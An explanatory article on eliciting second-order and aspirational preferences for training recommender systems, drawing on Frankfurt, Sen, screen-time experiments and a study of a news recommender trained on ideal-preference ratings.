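# Eliciting second-order and aspirational preferences as training data for AI systems

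## What it means to want to want something, and why behaviour does not record it

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or articles a person sees next. They learn mostly from behaviour, such as what people click, how long they watch and what they share. Some researchers and companies have also tried to collect people's reports of what they would like to want, which can differ a good deal from what they do. For example, a woman might spend her free evenings watching cat videos but wish that she read poetry. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) uses the same two pastimes in an invented dialogue at a technology firm, where one executive argues that if people keep watching the cat videos, the algorithm got it right. The woman's viewing history would support his view, since it contains hundreds of cat videos and no poems.

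Suppose a woman likes watching cat videos but wishes they appealed to her less. Her preference for the videos is a first-order preference, which is a preference for a thing or an activity. Her wish is a second-order preference, which is a preference about her own preferences. If poetry mostly bores her now but she would like to become someone who enjoys it, her preference for poetry is aspirational, meaning that she wants to have it but does not yet reliably have it or act on it. A reflective preference is one that forms or survives when she considers her goals and values. First-order preferences can be reflective too. For example, she might think it over and decide that cat videos are exactly what she needs after work.

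Other terms describe how others learn what a person prefers. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from behaviour. A stated preference is any preference a person expresses when asked, whether or not it concerns ideals, so "I like cats" counts. An ideal preference is the rating a person gives when asked how much she would ideally want something, and an actual preference is the rating she gives when asked how much she wants it now. Both are stated preferences, although people often treat "stated versus revealed" as though it meant "ideal versus actual".

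### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

The terms "first-order" and "second-order" desire go back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who asked in his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* what distinguishes persons from other creatures. He looked for the answer in the structure of the will rather than in intelligence. Animals want things, and some seem to deliberate, but he thought only humans want to have or to lack particular desires. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), an essay critical of the theory, writes the two orders of desire as "A wants to X" and "A wants to want to X".

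Frankfurt then distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, while a second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will, meaning the desire that actually moves one to act. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving without the corresponding volition. The same is true of a journalist who would like to feel the pull of conspiracy videos in order to write about it. An engineer who interpreted her wish as a request for more of these videos would misunderstand her.

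Frankfurt's best-known cases are addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. When the craving wins, he can fairly say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may have the same conflict but has no preference about which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. These differences matter a great deal to Frankfurt because he holds that a person has freedom of the will when her will conforms to her second-order volitions and she is free to secure that conformity. Yet all three addicts take the drug, so a record of their drug use would not distinguish them.

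It is not clear why the hierarchy should stop at the second order. The woman with the cat videos may come to dislike her own wish to read poetry, suspecting that it is snobbery left over from school, and a desire does not gain authority just by being about another desire. The philosopher Scanlon notes that Frankfurt, in his later articles, turned to how the higher-order elements relate to one another, and took having the will one wants to mean identifying wholeheartedly with some of them. Anyone who collects ideals as data faces the same problem, because one answer to one question about ideals may well record a second-order preference without showing whether the person identifies with it.

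### Choice and preference in economics

In economics, the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, starts from choices and requires them to be consistent. Its weak axiom holds, roughly, that someone who picks x when she could have had y should not pick y on another occasion when x is available. If her choices meet such conditions, the theorist can describe her as following a preference ordering.

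Amartya Sen criticised the inference from choice to preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and again in *Rational Fools* (1977). In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objects that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. He says a man with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses his example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though her liking for apples stays the same.

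Sen's remedy was similar to Frankfurt's. According to its abstract, *Rational Fools* replaces the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. A person can then rank the sets of tastes she might have and place her present set low.

The phrase "actions reveal preferences" is appealing partly because it is ambiguous. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) illustrates the ambiguity with a riot. A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, and in that sense the phrase is a truism. But joining does not show that he wants a change of government, since he may simply think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Likewise, watching a cat video to the end shows that the viewer preferred at that moment to keep watching, but any further claim about her needs more evidence.

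Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* assesses the reply of a group he calls neo-Samuelsonians, who regard Sen's arguments as innocuous. If "preference" is only a label for regularities in choice, then facts about a person's inner life cannot refute the theory, and a platform can use the label in that sense to predict clicks. But the platform's staff cannot then cite the same regularities as proof that people are getting what they want.

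### Twelve seconds of video

Recommenders apply the revealed-preference assumption on a very large scale. The philosopher Étienne Brown describes the usual process in an article for the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, *Recommended Selves* (2026). Software first removes or flags items that break the platform's rules and then narrows the remainder, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. For each of these a model that has learned from logs of past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share it, and how long she will stay on it. Broadly, the model estimates how people similar to her engaged with similar posts. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results, and this weighted sum, the ranking score, fixes the order, apart from a last reshuffle for variety. Brown gives a simplified formula from Luke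 Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray:

Score = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

The penalties are there because no real platform optimises for engagement alone. But every term that can raise a post's score is a prediction of behaviour, and the user's next reaction goes into the log the model learns from.

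Brown then imagines someone who scrolls past video x and stops at video y for twelve seconds. Both videos aim to catch the eye. He offers six explanations:

- She enjoys videos like y and would welcome more.
- Video y caught her eye, and she has no preference between the two kinds.
- Video y caught her eye, but she thinks such videos a waste of time and would rather get ones like x.
- Video y caught her eye, but she thinks both kinds a waste of time and would rather get some third kind, z.
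- She was not watching at all, because her spouse had started talking to her.
- She watched y because she hated it, and she wants no more of the sort.

The log entry is the same in all six cases, and she will probably get more videos like y. More data of the same type would help with some of the cases. The measurement error from a talking spouse should average out over many evenings, and indifference will show if she stops just as often for videos like x. But more data won't help with the third and fourth explanations, because she will keep stopping for such videos as long as they catch her eye, and each stop will add to the evidence for the wrong conclusion.

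Brown uses the term "volitional alignment" for agreement between the motives a person acts on and those she reflectively endorses. He gives the example of a lawyer who took up the law to please her parents and would like to be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work each day, but she does not endorse that want. Brown argues that feeds produce volitional misalignment by design, because they depend on signals that correlate poorly with second-order desires.

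Brown goes further and says that second-order desires cannot be inferred from behavioural data. That is a little too strong, because people sometimes act on these desires in ways that can be observed. Brown cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Setting a limit is behaviour, and it is good evidence that a person wants to be less controlled by their wants, but it does not show which videos they would rather have watched.

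The same problem arises outside feeds. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system infers a person's goals from their behaviour, often assuming that people choose optimally apart from random noise. Lyngs and colleagues point out that a system that makes this assumption may conclude that a smoker who tries and fails to quit truly prefers to smoke.

### A model of the divided user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the problem mathematically. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in their model tries only to make its users happy, so its failures are not caused by greed.

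The user is a composite of two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, who meet a stream of items. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value to system 2 of whatever the user could be doing elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants to go on.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call this the content's moreishness.

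A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 still gets something out of the content; this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then system 2 is done, but the user stays for as long as system 1 keeps reaching for the next item, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives the expected value of the visit to system 2, E[S], and its expected length, E[T]:

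E[S] = max( (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0 )

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 foresees all this. If the first expression inside the brackets is smaller than the second, the user does not visit, and T is zero.

Now set W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.75, and let the platform try more and more moreish content.

| Moreishness p | Expected length E[T], in items | Expected value to system 2, E[S] |
|---|---|---|
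| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes only the figures in the middle column. Sessions double in length while their value to the user dwindles, and then the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

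Suppose instead that p stays at 0 and the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest longer, so that q rises from 0.75 to 0.8. The expected session again grows from four items to five, but its value rises from 4 to 5, whereas making the content more moreish had cut it to 3. An analyst who sees only session lengths cannot tell these cases apart. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder the feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem, and without other information the plug-in would also have to favour whatever held attention.

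Moreishness is not always bad. The paper's analogy is salad, which a host can safely refill. If livelier content is also better, so that v̄ = 2 + p, value rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.88, when the average session is about 11.5 items long.

The paper is theoretical and does not measure how many real sessions resemble the table. It also assumes an answer to a question that Frankfurt found hard, by counting system 2's values as the person's own and system 1's as an obstacle. Neither system has any preference about the other's tastes. System 2 regrets the extra items, but the equations do not represent a wish to be less drawn to them. The model therefore captures the gap between behaviour and reflective preference, but not second-order preferences, which are one step further removed from logged behaviour.

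### Three questions that sound alike

When behaviour leaves so much open, one can ask people. Sen, quoted by Brown, had already said that economists needed "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion". *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) was an early call for this in the study of recommenders. The field had moved away from ratings and surveys because behavioural data are plentiful and predict future behaviour very well. But the paper cites a 2014 keynote in which Neil Hunt of Netflix admitted that the company's key metric, people watching films, could not distinguish a viewer who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

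Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible reasons why a user's words and behaviour might disagree. She may not understand her own desires, in which case her behaviour is the better guide for a designer. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour, and then recommendations that follow it will reinforce what she is trying to change. The disagreement alone does not show which reason applies. Some answers are also constructed preferences, which people form while answering.

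The executives in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues also disagree about what to ask users. One would occasionally interrupt users to have them rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. Another would show them a timeline of their past activities and ask how well each matched what they would like their ideal self to do. A third distrusts both methods and would rely on older users' experience or on experts' views of a good life. The executives disagree partly about who should decide, but they are also asking about different things. Three of these should be kept separate: what I predict I will enjoy, what I think is good for me, and what I wish I wanted.

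The woman with the cat videos can predict quite accurately that she will enjoy the next one. She can think it would be good for her to read an article about pension rules, and read it, without wanting to become a person who craves such articles. And she can wish she wanted poetry, perhaps because her closest friends love it, without thinking it would do her any good. She could therefore give different answers about the same poem if asked "Will you like this?", "Is this worth your time?" and "Do you wish you were more drawn to this?"

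Many datasets described as "what users really want" record only first-order preferences. A star rating, unlike a click, is a stated preference, and a recommender that predicts ratings well predicts enjoyment. But a woman who gives a cat video five stars is reporting only that she liked it. She would give it the same rating whether she was content with her taste for cat videos or wished she could lose it.

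## Surveys of how people want to use their phones and feeds

Researchers need a question other than a star rating to learn whether someone is content with how much she watches or with what the feed offers her. Surveys about phones and social media have mostly used four forms of question.

| What people answer or decide | Example | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| How much more or less they would ideally use something | By what percentage would you ideally have cut your phone use? | A change in total use, per person and sometimes per app |
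| Whether they are content with the time they spent | Are you happy with your time on this app? | A yes or no, per person and app |
| How they would divide a fixed budget | Ten coins to spread over eight posts | A share for each kind of content |
| Whether they will accept a limit on future use | A daily limit that starts tomorrow | A number of minutes, and a record of whether they keep to it |

### The ideal amount

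The screen-time experiment that Brown cites combined a question about ideal use with real limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reported it in *Digital Addiction*, a 2021 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2022. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. The ads did not mention phones or social media, which might have attracted people already worried about their use. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which logged the app on screen every five seconds. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who finished the study. At the start, they averaged 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Most of the results concern these six.

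The ideal-use question began with a statement that some people think they use their phone too much, while others are happy with their use or would like more. Participants then said whether their own use over the past three weeks had been too much, too little or about right. Those who answered "too much" or "too little" gave the percentage by which they would ideally have changed their use.

Forty-two percent of participants said their phone use was about right, and 0.5 percent said it was too little. The rest said it was too much, and on average they would have cut it by 34 percent. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) that returns to the 2020 data, reports that about 40 percent of all participants wanted a cut of more than a fifth. The average participant would have cut Facebook use by 22 percent, left email, news and maps unchanged, and used music and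 podcast apps slightly more.

These answers are ideal preferences about use rather than about desires. A woman who spent three weeks on her phone arranging care for her father might well say she would ideally have used it less, without wishing to change any of her desires. The question cannot distinguish her from someone who wishes she felt less drawn to Facebook.

### Limits that start tomorrow

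Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60 percent of participants a version of Phone Dashboard that let them set a daily time limit for each app. Any change took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Most participants could "snooze" the limit to get more time, some only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, but one group could not snooze.

In the first survey, only 23 percent of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limits, and 34 percent said they were not at all interested. Yet about 89 percent of those who got the tool set a binding limit at some point, one tight enough that it would have restricted their earlier use. The 78 percent that Brown cites are those who still had a binding limit more than three weeks after the last survey. The fall of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, is an average over everyone who got the tool, whether or not they set a limit.

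A binding limit is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the person setting it gives up an option she expects to want. A survey respondent may say she would like to spend less time on Facebook because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. If she expected to want the same thing tomorrow as today, she could simply stop after half an hour without a limit. Setting one shows that she expects her preferences to conflict, and which of them she wants to act on.

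The researchers also asked participants to choose several times between keeping the tool's limits for three more weeks and taking a sum of money, which varied each time. A few randomly chosen participants received what they had picked in one of these choices, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits, and 58 percent were willing to give up at least some money.

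Setting a time limit on an app looks like acting on what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, since the person does not want tomorrow's urge to be the desire that moves her. But economists can describe the same behaviour without any second-order desire, as a conflict between first-order preferences held at different times. Today she prefers to spend half an hour on Facebook tomorrow, and tomorrow she will prefer an hour. The limit fits both descriptions. It is good evidence of a conflict, but it does not show whether she wishes the urge would go away or would be happy to keep it as long as she gets to bed on time.

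People also sometimes accept a commitment to please the experimenter, or without thinking about it. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, whereas the best-known evidence for this worry comes from a one-off offer of an unfamiliar contract. Participants who set tighter limits also tended to report more symptoms of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This reply is persuasive, but the study's design still increased take-up. The surveys led people step by step through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers think the effect would have been smaller without this guidance. Only 5 percent of those who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, and the study excluded them.

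The strictness of a usage limit affects what someone's decision to set it shows about their preferences. *SwitchTube*, a paper first published in 2023 about an app for watching YouTube, describes such tools as enforcing the present self's wishes on the future self, and calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge for them. Setting a limit that the user can dismiss with one tap takes little commitment, so it is weak evidence that they want to cut back. A limit with no way out may put off people who want some help but fear an emergency, so their refusal would not mean that they were content with their current use.

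In the experiment, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level if people had obeyed them. Use actually fell by 22 minutes, mainly because people snoozed the limits. People spent about 12 of those 22 minutes on other apps on their phones, for which they were less likely to have set limits.

### How much use comes from temptation?

Allcott and colleagues needed a second treatment to estimate how much use people would have chosen in advance. They offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150, or about $2.50 per hour of use avoided. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three, apparently because using them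 less had weakened the habit.

Their model treats temptation as a sum of money. Suppose that, when a person plans ahead, x hours on the apps are worth u(x) to her. When the time comes, she chooses as if they were worth

u(x) + γx

where γ is the pull of the moment in dollars per hour. The estimate then takes three steps:

- The bonus shows how use responds to money. A price of $2.50 an hour cut daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so it would take about $2.68 an hour to cut it by a full hour.
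- The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours, in the first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour.
- Habit then amplifies temptation. An extra minute a day in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, about 0.49 in total. Without temptation, use would therefore eventually fall by 24.3 / (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.

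Forty-eight minutes is 31 percent of the 153 minutes that participants initially spent on the six apps. The claim that self-control problems account for about a third of social media use comes from this figure.

The 31 percent figure is a projection, and the limits themselves cut average use by only about half as much. One result counts against the projection. According to the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. However, most of their alternative assumptions give a larger estimate, as does weighting the sample to resemble the American population. Short videos have also become much more common since 2020, and the 2026 brief has no new data on them.

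Participants also vary widely around the average. In the brief, temptation accounts for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A platform that cut everyone's use by a third would frustrate many people who were already content.

### Happy or unhappy with the time spent

Moment, an iPhone app that tracked screen time, asked its users to answer yes or no to "Are you happy with your time spent?" for each app they used, according to the Internet Health Report, which published some of the results in 2018. Moment worked on the project with the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for technology that serves people's wellbeing. Quartz's *Your apps are making you miserable* reports that in data for 2017 up to early August, 61 percent of Facebook users were unhappy with their time on it, compared with 4 percent of Spotify users.

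Moment then compared how long the satisfied and dissatisfied users of each app spent on it. For Facebook in early 2018, the figures were 18 minutes a day for satisfied users and 47 for dissatisfied users. These figures describe different people, so they do not show that someone who goes from 18 minutes to 47 will become unhappy. Our World in Data uses the Moment data as an example of merely correlational evidence. However, Kevin Holesh, who developed Moment, said that each app had a "happiness breaking point", and some news reports treated the minutes as the cause of the unhappiness. If most people who answer "no" mean that they spend too long on the app, they would be expected to spend longer on it than others do.

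The number of people who answered is also unclear. The Washington Times (2017) reported a survey of 200,000 iPhone users. Baer, in *The apps that make us happiest*, reports that Moment supplied tracking data on half a million people, but that only about 20,000 of them rated their apps. All the respondents had chosen to install a screen-time tracker, so they probably worried about their phone use more than most people do.

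The ratings are still useful as a warning against measuring regret in minutes. In the data Baer describes, people spent almost an hour a day on Skype and about 40 minutes on FaceTime, and were happy with both. If Moment had recorded only time, these calls would have looked much like a Facebook habit.

### Ten coins for an ideal feed

Questions about screen time don't cover what people want to see. One way to find out is to have them divide a fixed budget, such as ten coins, among kinds of content. If they rated each kind separately, they could ask for more of everything, but with a fixed budget, an extra coin for science must come from something else.

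Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared how Americans aged 18 to 24 reacted to posts in a feed with what they wanted in an ideal one. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The posts included reliable and unreliable news, a fact-check, a conspiracy theory, partisan posts from both sides and items about science. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers call the coins a measure of stated preference, but they also measure ideal preference because the question is about an ideal feed.

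Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but had given that category one coin or none. They wanted to interview people with a gap, so they excluded four who showed none and analysed 20 participants. This means the study cannot show how common the gap is. The 20 gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but their engagement showed no such preference. This contrast is partly a result of selecting people who had a gap. The researchers also told participants to react instinctively to the first set of posts and to think about an ideal for the second, which may have widened the contrast.

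In an interview, each participant chose one of three invented users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They built an ideal feed for that user from 15 posts and compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random selections did. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a value, and many wanted a balance of political views. Relevance and entertainment came up less often.

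The researchers used invented users to reduce social desirability bias, but this meant participants judged what somebody else should see, which may not match what they would like to want themselves. For example, one participant disliked posts that tell people they are wrong, but included some because an independent voter might want to see both sides. People's coin allocations resembled the feeds they built more closely than they resembled the engagement feed, but this may be because both tasks reflect a shared view of what good news looks like.

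Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two knew they wanted educational and trustworthy content but could not apply those ideals to particular posts. They did not know which sources were reliable and ended up favouring posts that were controversial or eye-catching.

### Chatbots

Researchers have studied how much people use chatbots, and whether they depend on them, more than how much they would like to use them. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily. Among those who did not use them, 67 percent thought they were unlikely to start within a year, according to Search Engine Journal. That figure measures what people expect to do, which can differ from what they want to do, as when an employer requires someone to use a chatbot.

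Other studies look for signs of harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, measured emotional dependence and "problematic use". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive use. Some had tried to stop, which suggests they wanted to use chatbots less, but Reddit entries about addiction don't show what the average user wants.

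A measure of dependence and a question about ideal use could easily give different results. Someone might rely on a chatbot every day for spreadsheets and be glad of it, while someone else might ask for reassurance once a week and wish he didn't. The ideal-use question from the phone experiment would work well enough for chatbots, but researchers would have to ask it separately for each purpose. Otherwise, someone who wants to keep getting help with spreadsheets but stop asking for reassurance might report that her total use was about right.

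### Totals and shares instead of labels

Training a recommender to rank posts according to people's ideals requires judgements about particular posts for particular people. Most of the surveys described here collect less specific data.

Suppose a woman says she would ideally use Facebook 22 percent less. The platform could shorten her sessions, but her answer does not show which posts to drop. She might want to lose the arguments and keep the news of her friends, or the reverse. A 30-minute limit also leaves open what should fill the 30 minutes. A ranking model optimized only for shorter sessions could achieve them by showing her dull posts.

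A weekly yes-or-no question about an app is hardly better. If she sees 100 posts a day, one "no" covers 700 posts. An engineer could mark all 700 as regretted and hope that, over millions of users, the posts people really regret would stand out, but the model might learn mostly to recognise heavy users, since they tend to answer "no".

Coin allocations come closer to usable training data because they indicate which topics people want to see. If someone gives science three of her ten coins, a platform can reserve three in ten places in her feed for science. It then has to decide which posts count as science and which of those she would value, and the coins don't help with the second decision. If it picks the science posts that get the most clicks, it is again relying on behaviour instead of stated preferences.

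Labels for single posts would not capture everything people want from a feed. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can rate every post they see, and that people often judge a feed as a whole. One of their participants placed Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would get more than one kind of content. A rating of either post alone would not record that wish.

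## A news recommender trained on ideal preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked people how much they actually wanted to read each of a set of news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The ratings covered individual articles, not total use or broad topics. The researchers trained one recommender on each set of answers and tested both on several thousand new readers.

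### Wishing to like something more

The pair of questions comes from social psychology. S. Christian Wheeler, one of the four researchers, had worked with Kenneth DeMarree and others on actual–desired attitude discrepancies, which are gaps between how much someone likes a thing and how much they want to like it. *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies* (Wheeler and DeMarree, 2019) gives the example of a person who likes Scotch but wishes they liked it less, perhaps because of the cost or the hangovers. Someone else may dislike Scotch but wish they liked it because they want to seem sophisticated. Both wishes are second-order preferences, and Wheeler and DeMarree cite Frankfurt on the human capacity to have them.

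DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *Wanting other attitudes*, measured how common the gaps are. In one of their studies, 105 students at Ohio State University rated ten subjects, including abortion, Walmart, exercise and themselves, on a scale from −4 to +4. For each subject, they gave their actual attitude, the one they would ideally like to have and the one they felt they should have. Actual and ideal attitudes differed in 47 percent of cases. The students most often wanted a different attitude towards themselves (66 percent) and least often towards gay marriage (35 percent). Across all the subjects that Wheeler and DeMarree had asked about by 2019, the share of people who wanted a different attitude ranged from 16 percent for nudity to 77 percent for college students' attitudes to exams, with a median of nearly 50 percent.

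These gaps can last because people cannot simply decide what to like. Wheeler and DeMarree imagine a cheese lover who cares about animals and wants to like a vegan cheese, but it still tastes bad to her. Even so, such wishes seem to affect behaviour. In an experiment they describe, people who wanted to like coffee more than they did asked for more milk and sweetener in it. Among those committed to that wish, people who wished it more strongly also drank more of the coffee, though this result was only marginally significant.

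However, ideals are hard to separate from a sense of duty. In the study of ten topics, the correlation between ideal attitudes and "should" attitudes averaged 0.81, and the psychologists usually combine the two. They sometimes differ, as on abortion, where the average ideal attitude was slightly positive and the average "should" attitude slightly negative. A recommender trained on questions about ideals may therefore partly learn what people think they ought to read.

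Desired attitudes can also shift within minutes. DeMarree and colleagues asked 90 people for their views on a tax on junk food and then gave them false feedback. Some read that people with their view tended to have admirable qualities, such as thinking independently, while others read this about people with a different view. The gap between the attitude they had and the one they wanted averaged 0.6 points on a nine-point scale in the first group and 1.6 in the second. DeMarree and colleagues also warn that asking separately about actual and ideal attitudes may suggest to people that their answers should differ. They tried to prevent this by saying in the instructions that some people have no gap.

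### Two models for each article

In Khambatta and colleagues' training study, 898 participants each saw 52 social media posts of news articles. For each post, they rated how likely they were to read the article immediately and how likely they were to save it for later. They also answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" All four answers were on 100-point scales.

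As with ideal screen time, a high ideal rating doesn't necessarily express a second-order preference. A woman might give a rating of 90 to a long report on pensions because she would gladly read it if she had a free afternoon, or because she finds such reports dull and wishes she wanted to read them.

The researchers chose ten of the 52 articles as possible recommendations, based on the size of the gaps between people's actual and ideal ratings. For each of the ten, they trained two random forests, one to predict a person's actual rating and the other to predict their ideal rating. A random forest averages the predictions of a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of tests, such as whether they gave a certain celebrity story more than 60 for "read now", and ends in a predicted rating. Both forests used the same 84 inputs, which were each person's "read now" and "save for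 later" answers for the other 42 articles.

Only the label differs, so it accounts for any difference between the recommendations. But neither recommender learned from logged behaviour. The "actual" recommender learned from people's reports of what they wanted, so it is only a stand-in for a system that learns from clicks.

A new reader answered the same two questions about the 42 posts but was not asked about her ideals. The forests used her answers to predict her actual and ideal ratings for the ten articles she had not seen. Brown argues that a recommender designed to serve people's second-order desires would almost have to ask them what they want to see. This recommender asked 898 people about their ideals and used the patterns in their answers to infer everyone else's.

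To check the predictions, the researchers divided the 898 participants into ten groups and predicted each group's ratings with models trained on the other nine. The predictions were off by about 25 points on average. At least 55 percent of the time, the article with the highest predicted rating was among the person's own top three, compared with 30 percent for a random pick. This shows that the models work for people whose ratings they were not trained on, but the check did not test them on new articles. Each forest predicts ratings of only one article, so a new article would need many ratings and two forests of its own before the system could recommend it.

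An error of 25 points is large, and asking people about the item itself may work much better. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of the film-rating site MovieLens, found that a member's own guess about a specific film predicted their later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined. But that guess was about enjoyment, which the later rating could confirm. An ideal rating has no equivalent check, because a woman who reads the pension report and finds it dull may still have been right that she would ideally want to read it.

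### One article per reader

The researchers recruited 6,488 paid participants online for the main study. Each participant rated the 42 posts and then randomly received one of three recommendations: the article with their highest predicted actual rating, the article with their highest predicted ideal rating, or an article picked at random from the ten.

Participants first judged the recommendation and the company behind it. They then chose between reading the recommended article and getting one picked at random from the ten. Whatever they chose, they had to read the recommended article and afterwards answered questions about it.

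Both tailored recommendations did better than random ones on every measure. The primary analysis compared the actual and ideal conditions and covered only the 2,504 people for whom the two models had picked different articles. The figures in the table are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
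| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
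| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The researchers had registered eleven predictions in advance, including which type of recommendation would score higher on each measure, and ten held, so it is unlikely that they picked out favourable results afterwards. The failed prediction was that people would be more likely to want similar articles after an actual-preference recommendation. There was no difference among people who had chosen to read the recommended article, but among those who had turned it down and then had to read it, the ideal-preference group was more likely to want similar articles. Perhaps some people develop a taste for such articles once they have read one, which would matter a lot for aspirational preferences. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and the statistical test for a difference between the two groups was borderline.

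The study measures lost engagement as the 12-point drop in choosing to read the recommended article. This choice differs from an ordinary click because the alternative was a random article instead of the rest of a feed. Sixty percent of those offered their ideal-preference article chose the random one.

The results most relevant to a company's income are also the weakest. People who got an ideal-preference article said they would pay 35 cents a month more, but the question was hypothetical, whereas some participants in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues actually gave up money to keep their limits. A strict correction for eleven tests would require a p-value below about 0.005. The other differences in the table meet that threshold, but those for willingness to pay (p = 0.012) and using the service again (p = 0.028) do not.

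### The price of an ideal

The training data allow a closer look at what people give up, because those participants had rated all ten articles on both scales. The researchers worked out which articles their models would have recommended to each person. The two models disagreed for 448 of the 898 participants, who had given the articles these average ratings:

| Participants' own ratings | Article the actual-preference model would pick | Article the ideal-preference model would pick | Change |
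|---|---|---|---|
| How much they actually wanted to read it | 56.53 | 52.09 | −4.44 |
| How much they would ideally want to read it | 50.31 | 65.06 | +14.76 |

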